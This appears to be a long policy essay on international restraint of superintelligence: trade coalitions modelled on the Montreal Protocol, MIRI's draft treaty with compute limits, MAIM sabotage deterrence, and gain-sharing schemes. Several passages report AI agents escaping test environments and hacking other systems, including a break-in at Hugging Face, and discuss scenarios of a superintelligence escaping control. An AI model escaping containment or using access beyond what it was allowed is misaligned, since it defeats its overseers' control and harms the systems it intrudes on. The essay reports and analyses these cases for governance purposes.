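A country with no prospect of building superintelligence would give up little by joining a coalition against it, so a modest trade penalty might be enough to persuade it. A government that expected superintelligence to bring trillions of dollars a year, or military dominance, would be like Nordhaus's regions at $100 a ton. Losing tens of billions in trade would not persuade it to join, so the coalition would have to keep it from getting the equipment to build superintelligence.

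### The Montreal Protocol

Trade measures have helped at least one environmental treaty grow to include every country. In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, every UN member later ratified it, and the world had phased out CFCs by 2010.

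From 1 January 1990, *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties. The original wording, also published by UNEP, barred developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to non-parties from 1993 and provided for a later ban on importing products that contained them. A country that stayed out could therefore lose foreign customers for its refrigerators as well as its CFCs.

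The measures were meant both to attract members and to stop factories from moving to countries without limits. Brack reports that negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more. The measures exempted non-parties that could show they were keeping to the limits. A coalition on superintelligence could copy this exemption for a government that accepted inspections but could not get a treaty through its parliament.

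*Earth stewardship* gives the threat to restrict trade part of the credit for the protocol's success. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists other advantages: scientists agreed about the cause of the damage, people understood the danger of skin cancer, industry had reasonable substitutes for CFCs, and most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. The trade measures gave countries another reason to join an agreement that most already expected to benefit from, so they are weak evidence that a coalition could get a country to give up something it believed would decide its future.

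The ozone layer could recover even though some countries joined the Montreal Protocol late. Membership did not become universal until 2009, 20 years after the treaty took effect. If a country capable of building superintelligence waited that long to join an agreement, it could easily have built it by then.

### The agreement that MIRI drafted

The fullest draft of a treaty against superintelligence has 15 articles. Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. The United States and China would lead the coalition and try to recruit every other country. Members could have AI chips under supervision, but countries outside the coalition would find it very hard to get any.

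The draft limits training by the number of calculations it takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and developers may use only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
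| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the ban below that level because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computation, and because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

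People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues judged this safe in 2025, when it was not obvious that any model could help much in creating superintelligence. They warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, the coalition would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would require more intrusive inspections. AI now does a growing share of that research, so this part of the draft already looks out of date.

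Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a registered facility. Private owners could keep their chips, though they might have to move smaller clusters. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, while 100,000 could reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, and would then update the list at least every 90 days. The 120-day deadline looks too short, because Scher and colleagues expect the smallest clusters to take until the second year.

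Limits on chips would gradually stop working if algorithms kept improving, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training it across scattered sites, and better AI chips. The coalition would monitor some of this work and ban the rest, and members could not fund, teach or publish banned research in any country. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue.

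If a member suspected cheating, it could ask for a special inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. But each one would need the unanimous approval of an executive council that at first consisted only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and see everything the coalition's inspectors find.

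Penalties would escalate gradually. A member under suspicion would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against facilities that were trying to build superintelligence, including those in countries that had not joined. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if the great powers made this threat clearly, even a leader who did not believe in the danger would probably not defy them.

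A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them over. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. This penalty for leaving is far larger than the one Grabisch and colleagues studied. A small member would probably have to accept it. If the United States or China refused, only the other would have much chance of forcing it to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters.

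### What a non-party would need

If a rich country with no chip industry stayed outside this coalition and tried to build superintelligence, the coalition could refuse to help it at several points.

| What the country needs | Who can refuse it | How it might get round a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia, their main designer, and TSMC in Taiwan, their main manufacturer | Chips it already has, or smuggled ones |
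| Machines to make its own chips | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips | Older machines, or many years of development |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States | Stockpiles |
| Rented computing power | Data-centre owners in member states | Front companies, or data centres in other non-parties |
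| Experienced researchers | Member governments, through their own laws | High salaries, or secret remote work |

MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* still treats Nvidia, TSMC and ASML as the main bottlenecks. If the United States, China and their close allies were all members, MIRI thinks it would be almost impossible for an outsider to make leading AI chips. An outsider's existing chips would wear out or become obsolete within a few years. The draft would let non-members rent members' chips under supervision, though the coalition could ban that too.

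If China were the outsider, the coalition would be much weaker. China has its own AI chips and is trying to copy every step of the supply chain, though MIRI describes its progress as slow. Current American policy treats China as an outsider, and a new rule extends that policy to rented computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026) that the rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using overseas data centres to access Nvidia chips without importing them.

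The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If the forecast is right and Moonshot's research slows as much as its releases, the company would fall another six months behind every year.

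That would be a large effect, but Moonshot would still be making progress. Despite years of export controls, its best model was only about three months behind the best public models at the beginning of December. The United States could offer to ease the controls in exchange for China joining a coalition. But the controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which would make China harder to stop if it stayed outside.

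### Where the coalition could break

Better algorithms are the most serious long-term threat. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. If a dangerous model initially took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a hundred times the draft's limit, 10,000 H100s could train it in about four months. After just under six years at that rate, 16 H100s could train it in the same time, so the country would not need a cluster large enough to register. If the research limits slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, reaching that point would take about 16 years.

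The real training requirement is unknown, but the comparison shows why limits on research matter. MIRI expects a non-party with few chips to need many years to make up for the shortage with better algorithms, but a single discovery could shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about as much improvement as two years of ordinary progress. A non-party could also download an open-weight model and use it for AI research.

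Existing chips are a more immediate problem. A country planning to stay outside could stockpile them before the coalition formed, and members could hide some from the register. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find sites with 10,000 chips or more, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. One small site might be harmless, but a government could connect many of them, so the draft restricts research on training spread across many sites.

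Researchers can move more easily than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to building the most capable models. Even a few dozen of them could considerably help a country outside the coalition if they moved there. MIRI proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would also make them more expensive to hire away. The International Science and Technology Center did something similar for former Soviet weapons scientists, starting in 1994. MIRI also proposes discouraging people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states and arresting those who break the research ban abroad. These measures would restrict the freedom of people who broke no law when they learned their skills.

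Companies could weaken the coalition before it formed by lobbying their governments not to join. Firms in non-parties would not have to pay for inspections or obey limits, so they could undercut firms in member states. MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-parties, much as the Montreal Protocol banned imports of CFCs. This would protect firms inside a large coalition, but if the coalition were small, most customers would be outside it, and the ban could hurt members more than anyone else.

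Members could also cheat by moving forbidden research to a country outside the coalition. A country with no ambition to build superintelligence could therefore still be dangerous if it were willing to host someone else's project.

### What partial coverage means for the claim

MIRI concedes that without global coverage a pause "cannot fully eliminate the risk" of a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. A universal agreement would not be completely safe either, because it would not remove the threat of secret projects inside member states, which Scher and colleagues also count among the main threats to their plan.

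Suppose, with invented numbers, that every state able to build superintelligence joins a coalition. Over ten years, there is a 5% chance that a member cheats and causes a catastrophe, and a 2% chance that a country outside the coalition causes one. The total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. If all the remaining countries signed and kept their word, it would fall to 5%. But if developers kept racing while diplomats sought the last signatures, and racing carried a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, a one-year delay would cancel the benefit.

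If the non-party were China, the chance of a catastrophe from outside the coalition might be 30% instead of 2%, and the total chance would be 33.5%. China's signature would then reduce the risk far more than those of a hundred other countries. For safety, the coalition needs only the countries that could build superintelligence, supply the equipment or host a project, although that list will grow as the technology gets cheaper.

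A universal agreement would still be fairer. Scher and colleagues say that a halt "must extend to all countries", meaning that the coalition must be able to stop a project anywhere, even in a country that has not signed. Such countries would live under a rule they had never accepted. Most members would not have much more say, since the United States and China could amend the treaty by agreement between themselves. Other members could only make recommendations, unless the two leaders let them onto the council.

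This is uncomfortably close to the joint monopoly that the founder of YouCongress fears. An important difference is that the draft would bar the two countries from having superintelligence too. But they could later agree to lift the ban, and nothing in the draft would make them share what they built. MIRI does want members to have access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and rich members to help poorer ones with the costs. Those benefits would make joining more attractive but would not give anyone a claim on superintelligence.

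### Coalitions without the leaders

Countries that cannot lead in AI could also form a coalition without waiting for the United States and China. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Miotti co-wrote, proposes a binding agreement that would not need the superpowers' cooperation at the start. Its members would put trade pressure on countries that kept working towards superintelligence, increasing it as more countries joined. Aguirre's September 2026 proposal requires less coordination, because each country would use its own laws to shut unsafe AI companies out of its market. The 22 countries in a declaration led by Finland and Norway that month might be early candidates for either plan, though they have committed only to a principle.

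Nordhaus's results suggest that such a coalition would need to be large from the start, since a few small economies cannot do much damage by restricting trade. A small coalition could do more if it included the countries that supply the chip industry. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could together cut off the most advanced lithography machines, most high-bandwidth memory and most advanced chip production.

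On Gan's assumptions, a developer that got no new chips for two years would have a sixteenth of the compute it would otherwise have had, and would do research at a quarter of the speed. But it could still use its existing chips to finish a project that was already close to superintelligence.

The three suppliers would lose a great deal of income, and South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their security. Washington could retaliate in ways that Nordhaus's model leaves out. Scher and colleagues do not think any agreement is viable unless both the United States and China join. Refusing to supply chips might still help get them to negotiate.

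The European Union already has one of the powers that Aguirre recommends. The Next Web reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

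A company with $100 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $3 billion, a large sum but less than it would expect to gain from superintelligence. Losing the European market would cost it more, but it could accept that loss, keep building at home, and sell to other customers or its own government. It could also use a superintelligence only inside the company. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the law's research exemption already puts the tests that led to the hacking outside the Commission's authority.

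If shutting the company out of the European market did not slow it down, Europeans would face the same danger and get less of the benefit. The threat of losing market access therefore protects Europeans from superintelligence only if a developer wants that access enough to change what it builds.

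## Restraint through the threat of sabotage

A government could threaten to disable a rival's superintelligence project if it cannot persuade the rival to stop or make the project too expensive to continue. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers will make this threat even without a treaty, and that it could keep each of them from trying to dominate the rest. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

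They argue that states would have a reason to intervene in a rival's project whether or not those states thought alignment was possible. If the rival lost control of its superintelligence, everyone would be in danger. If it kept control, it might become strong enough to subdue even countries with nuclear weapons.

The threat works only if a state notices the project, judges that it is close to giving its owner dominance, and makes a threat that the owner believes. The owner must also prefer stopping to carrying on. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives rough odds for a case in which the United States leads and China makes the threats. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, Delaney puts the chance that China would attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them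 by six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60%. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not mount a serious attack | 28% |
| China attacks and the United States carries on | 17% |
| China attacks and the United States backs down | 25% |

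Delaney counts only the last row as a success for MAIM. On these guesses, MAIM is not much more likely to work than to leave two nuclear powers in an unresolved fight. The table omits the best case for MAIM, in which the United States foresees these outcomes and never races, so China has nothing to attack.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction. During the Cold War, neither superpower could destroy enough of the other's nuclear weapons to escape retaliation, so neither attacked.

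| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | To devastate the attacker | To disable the AI project, and perhaps to attack more widely |
| When it would act | After an attack | Before the rival finishes |
| What would trigger it | A nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake | A bid for dominance, which is hard to define |
| What keeps it stable | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that stay vulnerable |

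*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses part of the difference in a formula. Let *π* be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the loss from striking in either case. A first strike makes sense only if victory is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. With invented values of 10 for *I* and 1,000 for *D*, victory must be worth more than 122 if the chance of success is 90%, and more than 9,100 if it is 10%. A country that keeps its missiles safe therefore gives its enemy less reason to strike first, so it can wait.

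Waiting is much less safe in a race to superintelligence. The winner might leave the loser with no means of retaliating, and if the winner lost control of its system, the loser would be ruined too. This is why the threat in MAIM is to sabotage a project before it is finished.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the think tank RAND, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully, whereas MAIM would keep both sides constantly ready to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that they used the nuclear comparison only to explain the idea. They think American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme are a closer parallel, and they want MAIM to last only for some years, until states can agree on something more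 stable. But Iran is far weaker than the United States and has no nuclear weapons, so attacks on its programme are poor evidence of what would happen if China and the United States attacked each other's AI projects.

### Seeing the project

Spies and satellites can find large data centres more easily than they can find a better algorithm. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had needed so little computing power. A state that watched only chips and buildings could miss a project like this, or mistakenly attack a country that was buying chips for an ordinary cloud computing service.

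False alarms could be common even if intelligence agencies were good at detecting threats. Suppose that 5% of suspicious projects are bids for dominance, and that an agency recognises 90% of these but also raises the alarm over 10% of the harmless ones. Only 32% of its alarms would be correct, so if a government attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

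Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading AI projects are currently easy to watch, because they need enormous data centres and most companies have poor security. The evidence from 2026 supports their point about security, since even OpenAI's test environment failed to contain its agents. But poor security also causes confusion. It took a week for anyone to trace the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI. If runaway American agents broke into a Chinese laboratory at a tense time, Beijing could easily mistake it for deliberate sabotage.

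Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because a developer that fears sabotage has reason to hold back no matter who might carry it out. That is true of deterring the developer, but it does not help a government that has just been attacked decide whom to blame.

### Deciding when it is too close

The clearest line Hendrycks and Khoja propose is fully automated AI research, or an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation without people. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect a country to approach any such line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. AI's growing share of Anthropic's research fits this worry, since it is hard to say which percentage should have led another government to threaten the company.

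MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that a line at fully automated research comes very late. If AI then improved within days or weeks, the breakout time would be too short for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

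A vague red line probably works better for attacks on power grids than for AI research. Nobody brings down a foreign power grid in the normal course of business, so a cautious government can stay well away from the line. But AI companies do research every day and, as MIRI points out, cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, so a developer could cross the line without knowing it.

Uncertainty about the line could also lead a state to attack too early. Arnold describes how each side might think the other is about to attack and decide to strike first. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame it on the race to superintelligence, which would frighten rivals even if no one had thought of MAIM. They expect agreed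 warning steps and regular talks to make an early attack less likely.

This is a good answer if the two governments already fear each other's projects. If they don't, telling them to prepare attacks could create that fear. Mazarr, writing in early 2026, thought neither government yet expected a sudden, decisive shift in power. That may be changing. *Qiushi* has published its article on an intelligence explosion, and the two presidents have begun to discuss catastrophic risks.

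### Making the threat believable

Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses that escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks to military strikes. The early steps would show that a state was serious while giving its rival time to back down. Mazarr doubts that the threat of military strikes is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

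Even the lower steps could be dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they could ignore China's threats.

A developer could also make itself harder to disable by spreading its work over many sites or building underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive, because the largest data centres need so much power and cooling, and a company that spent years on it would fall behind. They also recommend against it because a rival would see a heavily protected project as preparation for a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that once a project could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten it only with missiles, and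 the situation would become dangerously unstable.

Delaney suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should not want AI companies to adopt the very strongest cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see into the projects and disrupt them without using missiles. But that security also keeps criminals and terrorists from stealing a dangerous model. Anthropic delayed its next training run in November partly to protect its models from theft. Most people concerned about safety would welcome this, but under MAIM a foreign government might find it alarming.

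Two RAND proposals from 2026 recommend roughly the opposite of MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, to watch each other closely, and to make their data centres and wider societies better able to survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and say explicitly that their strategy does not restrict the pace of progress. These proposals could make war less likely, especially if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. They would do little for anyone who expects a superintelligence to escape control, because that would be much harder to survive than a cyberattack.

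### Whether the rival would stop

Rehman and colleagues argue that a country loses its project whether it abandons it or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try to complete it. This may be the most damaging criticism of using the threat of sabotage as a restraint.

An invented example shows when they would be right. Suppose a country values success at 100 and a failed attempt at −10. If sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping the project, the expected value of trying is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12. Sabotage would need at least a 91% chance of stopping the project to deter the attempt. If the rival also threatened wider attacks that lowered the value of failure to −50, a 67% chance would be enough, but carrying out that threat would be much more likely to start a war.

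MIRI doubts that sabotage could come close to 91%, because a developer can restart a damaged training run and an attack is unlikely to reach all of its computers. In war games about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but the MIRI essay reports no game in which it stopped AI development. The results of war games depend on what the organisers and players believe, so they are weak evidence about real attacks.

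Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it stopped nobody. A country that feared sabotage would have to spend money on protection, and might avoid the riskiest kinds of research if those were the most likely to provoke an attack. A slower race would also leave more time for alignment. But if the delay came from damaged equipment and frightened staff, developers might not use it to work on safety, because a country that had just lost six months to sabotage would have a strong reason to make up the time.

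The example also assumes that the country wants to win. If its leaders thought their own superintelligence would probably kill them, success would be worth much less than 100 and a weaker threat would be enough. The threat of sabotage therefore works best when the two sides are in something like the assurance game, where they would both rather stop anyway.

### From threats to inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want great powers to depend on spies and saboteurs indefinitely. They hope a state that can disable a rival's project could demand inspections in return for leaving it alone. The two sides might then use AI to help inspect data centres while revealing little about them, and build switches that let either side turn off a dangerous project.

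MIRI finds this circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to attack when a rival crosses a line unless it can detect the crossing, and for that it needs the inspections the threat is meant to secure. It could threaten ordinary data centres or other property until the rival let inspectors in, but governments usually resist blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to start with the espionage that states already carry out. That seems possible, though spies would have to find enough to justify a threat before any inspectors arrived.

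Inspections would make the threat far safer. If they cut the false alarms in the earlier example from 10% of harmless projects to 1%, the share of correct alarms would rise from 32% to 83%. Delaney also thinks a lasting balance depends on verification, because a country that cannot check its rival will be tempted to race in secret before the rival does.

The threat of sabotage could in turn help enforce an agreement. In Gan's model of a pause between the United States and China, the threat to restart the race after a breach is not believable if the race is likely to kill everyone. A threat to disable only the secret project that broke the agreement would be more believable, because carrying it out would not require restarting the race. MIRI's later draft treaty includes force as a last resort for much the same reason.

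In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI proposes setting the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the collection of large numbers of them in one place. Inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can measure a model's abilities, and a state that detected a breach would have more time to respond, but people would have to wait for some of AI's benefits. An arrangement with early limits, inspectors and agreed penalties is also very close to a treaty, so it loses MAIM's main advantage of not requiring states to sign an agreement.

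### Who gets protection

A state gets a say under MAIM if it can disable a superintelligence project, whether or not it could build one. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to attack, because its AI industry is too weak to catch up. MAIM could therefore give Russia influence over superintelligence that it would not have in a race. Most countries could neither build a superintelligence nor credibly threaten an American or Chinese data centre, so they would have no influence.

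Countries that make no threats would still be safer if the threats worked, because nobody would have built a superintelligence that could escape. If the threats failed, these countries could suffer from a war they did not start. Those that host American or Chinese data centres might become targets. Taiwan would be especially exposed, because Hendrycks and Khoja count the supply chain for AI chips among the weak points that a powerful state could exploit.

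The threat also protects the balance of power more reliably than it protects people. Suppose the United States and China agreed to build a superintelligence together and share control of it. Neither would have to fear domination by the other, and the two countries best able to stop the project would be the ones running it. They might accept a risk of catastrophe that was far too high for everyone else.

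Hendrycks and colleagues envision a time when several states supervise the last steps to superintelligence and negotiate how to share the benefits. But a country's share usually depends on what it can offer or threaten. Russia could demand a share in return for not attacking, while a country such as Malawi would have to rely on the generosity of the others.

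## Ways to share the gains without universal agreement

People who cannot threaten a superintelligence project may still have a claim on its gains. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argued that because whoever builds superintelligence endangers everyone, including people who never agreed to it, fairness requires that everyone at least get a share if it goes well. He proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and to serve "widely shared ethical ideals".

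Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but "would receive her share of the risk". They think fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits too. They also suggest a more general Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers would consider paying people for being exposed to a risk, whether or not the harm occurs. Ordinary liability pays only after an injury, which doesn't help if the victim is dead or the culprit can't afford the damages. But they warn that compensation could discourage useful experiments, and that charging innovators for the risks they create without rewarding them for the benefits they bring to others could be worse than doing neither.

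### How large the share would have to be

In the earlier invented example, superintelligence brings the world either a gain of 100 or a loss of 1,000, and the builder's country takes 60 of the gain or bears 40 of the loss. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the world as a whole has an expected gain of 45, but everyone outside the builder's country has an expected loss of 10. The outsiders would break even if their share of the gain rose from 40 to about 50.5, because 0.95 × 50.5 is about 0.05 × 960. The builder's country would still have an expected gain of about 45 after giving up that share.

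At other levels of risk, the outsiders need 960*p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Gain the outsiders need to break even | What the builder's country can then expect |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | +56 |
| 5% | 51 | +45 |
| 7% | 72 | +23 |
| 9% | 95 | +1 |
| 10% | 107, more than the whole gain | – |

Even the whole gain would not compensate them for a 10% risk, so sharing the gains can make only small risks fair.

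A fixed share would also do little to make the builder careful. If the builder always had to leave outsiders 51, it would still go ahead at any risk up to about 55%, compared with 60% when it left them 40. If its payment had to rise with the risk, as in the table, it would stop at 9%, as the world as a whole would want. But someone would have to estimate the risk. Experts disagree widely about it, and the builder would have an incentive to argue for a low figure.

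Outsiders could break even on average without having agreed to the gamble. They would get their 51 only if they survived, and many people would refuse a one-in-twenty chance of losing their families no matter how much they were offered. The group could also break even while most of its members got nothing. Even a generous scheme that paid everyone would not give them a chance to refuse the decision.

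### Why a builder might agree

A developer that does not know whether it will win the race has a selfish reason to agree to share. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of gaining 100. If they agree to split it, each gets 50 for certain, which is usually better than an even chance of 100 because the second 50 is worth less to a country than the first. *Superintelligence* suggests that most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Bostrom allows for exceptions, since some people want to be richer than everyone else, and extra wealth might keep its value if future technology let the rich buy much longer lives or greater mental abilities.

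This insurance is most attractive while nobody knows who will win. With American companies now ahead, the United States has less reason to want it than it would have had in 2014.

Sharing the gains with rivals could also make the race safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race in which a developer has a strong reason to release its system early if it expects the loser to get nothing. If the rivals will split the prize equally, that reason disappears, and each can decide by weighing the benefits against the danger of misalignment. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more precautions when they mind less about losing. Only sharing with rivals has this effect, so giving part of the gains to Malawi would be fairer but would not make China slow down.

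The gains might be so large that a builder could do a lot of good by sharing a small part of them. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, 5% of its output would give every person $40,000 a year. They think the most important thing in such a world would be that a very rich state gave something, since even 0.1% of its output could give everyone an excellent quality of life. The poor would then live well but still depend on the state that paid them.

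### Four schemes

None of the main schemes for sharing the gains needs every country to join.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | An AI company that has signed it | People or good causes worldwide, through a fund | Annual profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world output | Courts, if the fund sues |
| Open global investment | The company, through dividends and a higher share price | Shareholders in any country | Ordinary profits, or the hope of them | Company law and the host country's courts |
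| Project modelled on Intelsat | The project, out of its earnings | Member states, roughly in line with what they invest | The project's earnings | A treaty and the members' votes |
| Supervised compute | Mainly the coalition's richer members | States that join and follow the rules | Membership | The coalition, by withholding chips |

In Bostrom's original version of the **windfall clause**, a company would keep its profits up to about $1 trillion a year and give the rest to humanity. States could make a similar promise, for example to share the excess with everyone if their economy grew to more than 90% of the world's.

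*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed the version for companies. Companies would sign voluntarily, but the promise would then be legally binding. Suppose world output is $100 trillion, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion, and the clause takes 20% of any profit above 1% of world output. The company would owe $800 billion, just under $100 for each person alive. Bostrom's version would raise that to almost $500 per person.

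O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law would let directors sign a promise to share windfall profits, because a windfall is so unlikely that the promise costs shareholders little, while the goodwill it earns could be valuable. This argument is harder to make once a company tells investors that superintelligence is only a few years away.

Enforcing the clause could also be difficult. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* discusses when a company would do better to break the contract and face the consequences, which lawyers call efficient breach. Suppose the company owes $800 billion, and spending $10 billion on lawyers would give it a 30% chance of paying nothing. Fighting would save it $230 billion on average, after legal fees. The company might also move the profits to another company that had never signed.

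**Open global investment.** *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a stage before full superintelligence. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. Shares with extra votes might go only to citizens of countries that had accepted rules for responsible AI. Host governments would still regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them.

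Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, to compare the scheme with a nationalised American project. Share ownership around the world probably scores between 0.90 and 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. Open investment would therefore spread the gains more widely than a national project, but still very unequally, because the richest 1% own almost half the world's wealth. Bostrom suggests governments and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest.

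Investors abroad can already buy shares in several of the leading developers, but buying a share at the market price doesn't compensate them for the risk they face from AI. Compensating the girl in Azerbaijan would mean giving her shares, or a claim on a fund that held them. The fund could be something like the "Windfall Trust", which *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes as a trust for all living people that would receive a percentage of the returns from advanced AI.

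One option is a project modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation based in Washington that built a global satellite network. A member's votes depended mainly on how much it invested and how much it used the network, but a second chamber gave each country one vote. The United States dominated at first but gradually lost influence to other members, who also earned a return on their investment.

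Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a similar organisation for AGI. In this proposal, most of the expected benefit comes from giving the project a monopoly and making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Intelsat never had a monopoly, because the Soviet Union and its allies set up a competitor called Intersputnik and several other countries launched their own satellites. If China stayed out of an AGI project, it would probably build a rival too.

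Bostrom adds that such a project would be slow to set up and expensive for governments, and that staff from many countries would struggle to keep its work secret. But a large membership would make it easier to share the gains with people outside the project. *Superintelligence* points out that if 90% of humanity belonged, members could bring everyone else up to their own level by giving away 10% of what they had.

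**Supervised compute.** MIRI's proposed coalition could give members access to its computing clusters, which would let it start sharing benefits without building superintelligence. For example, a hospital could use a cluster to run a diagnostic model while the ban on larger training runs remained in force.

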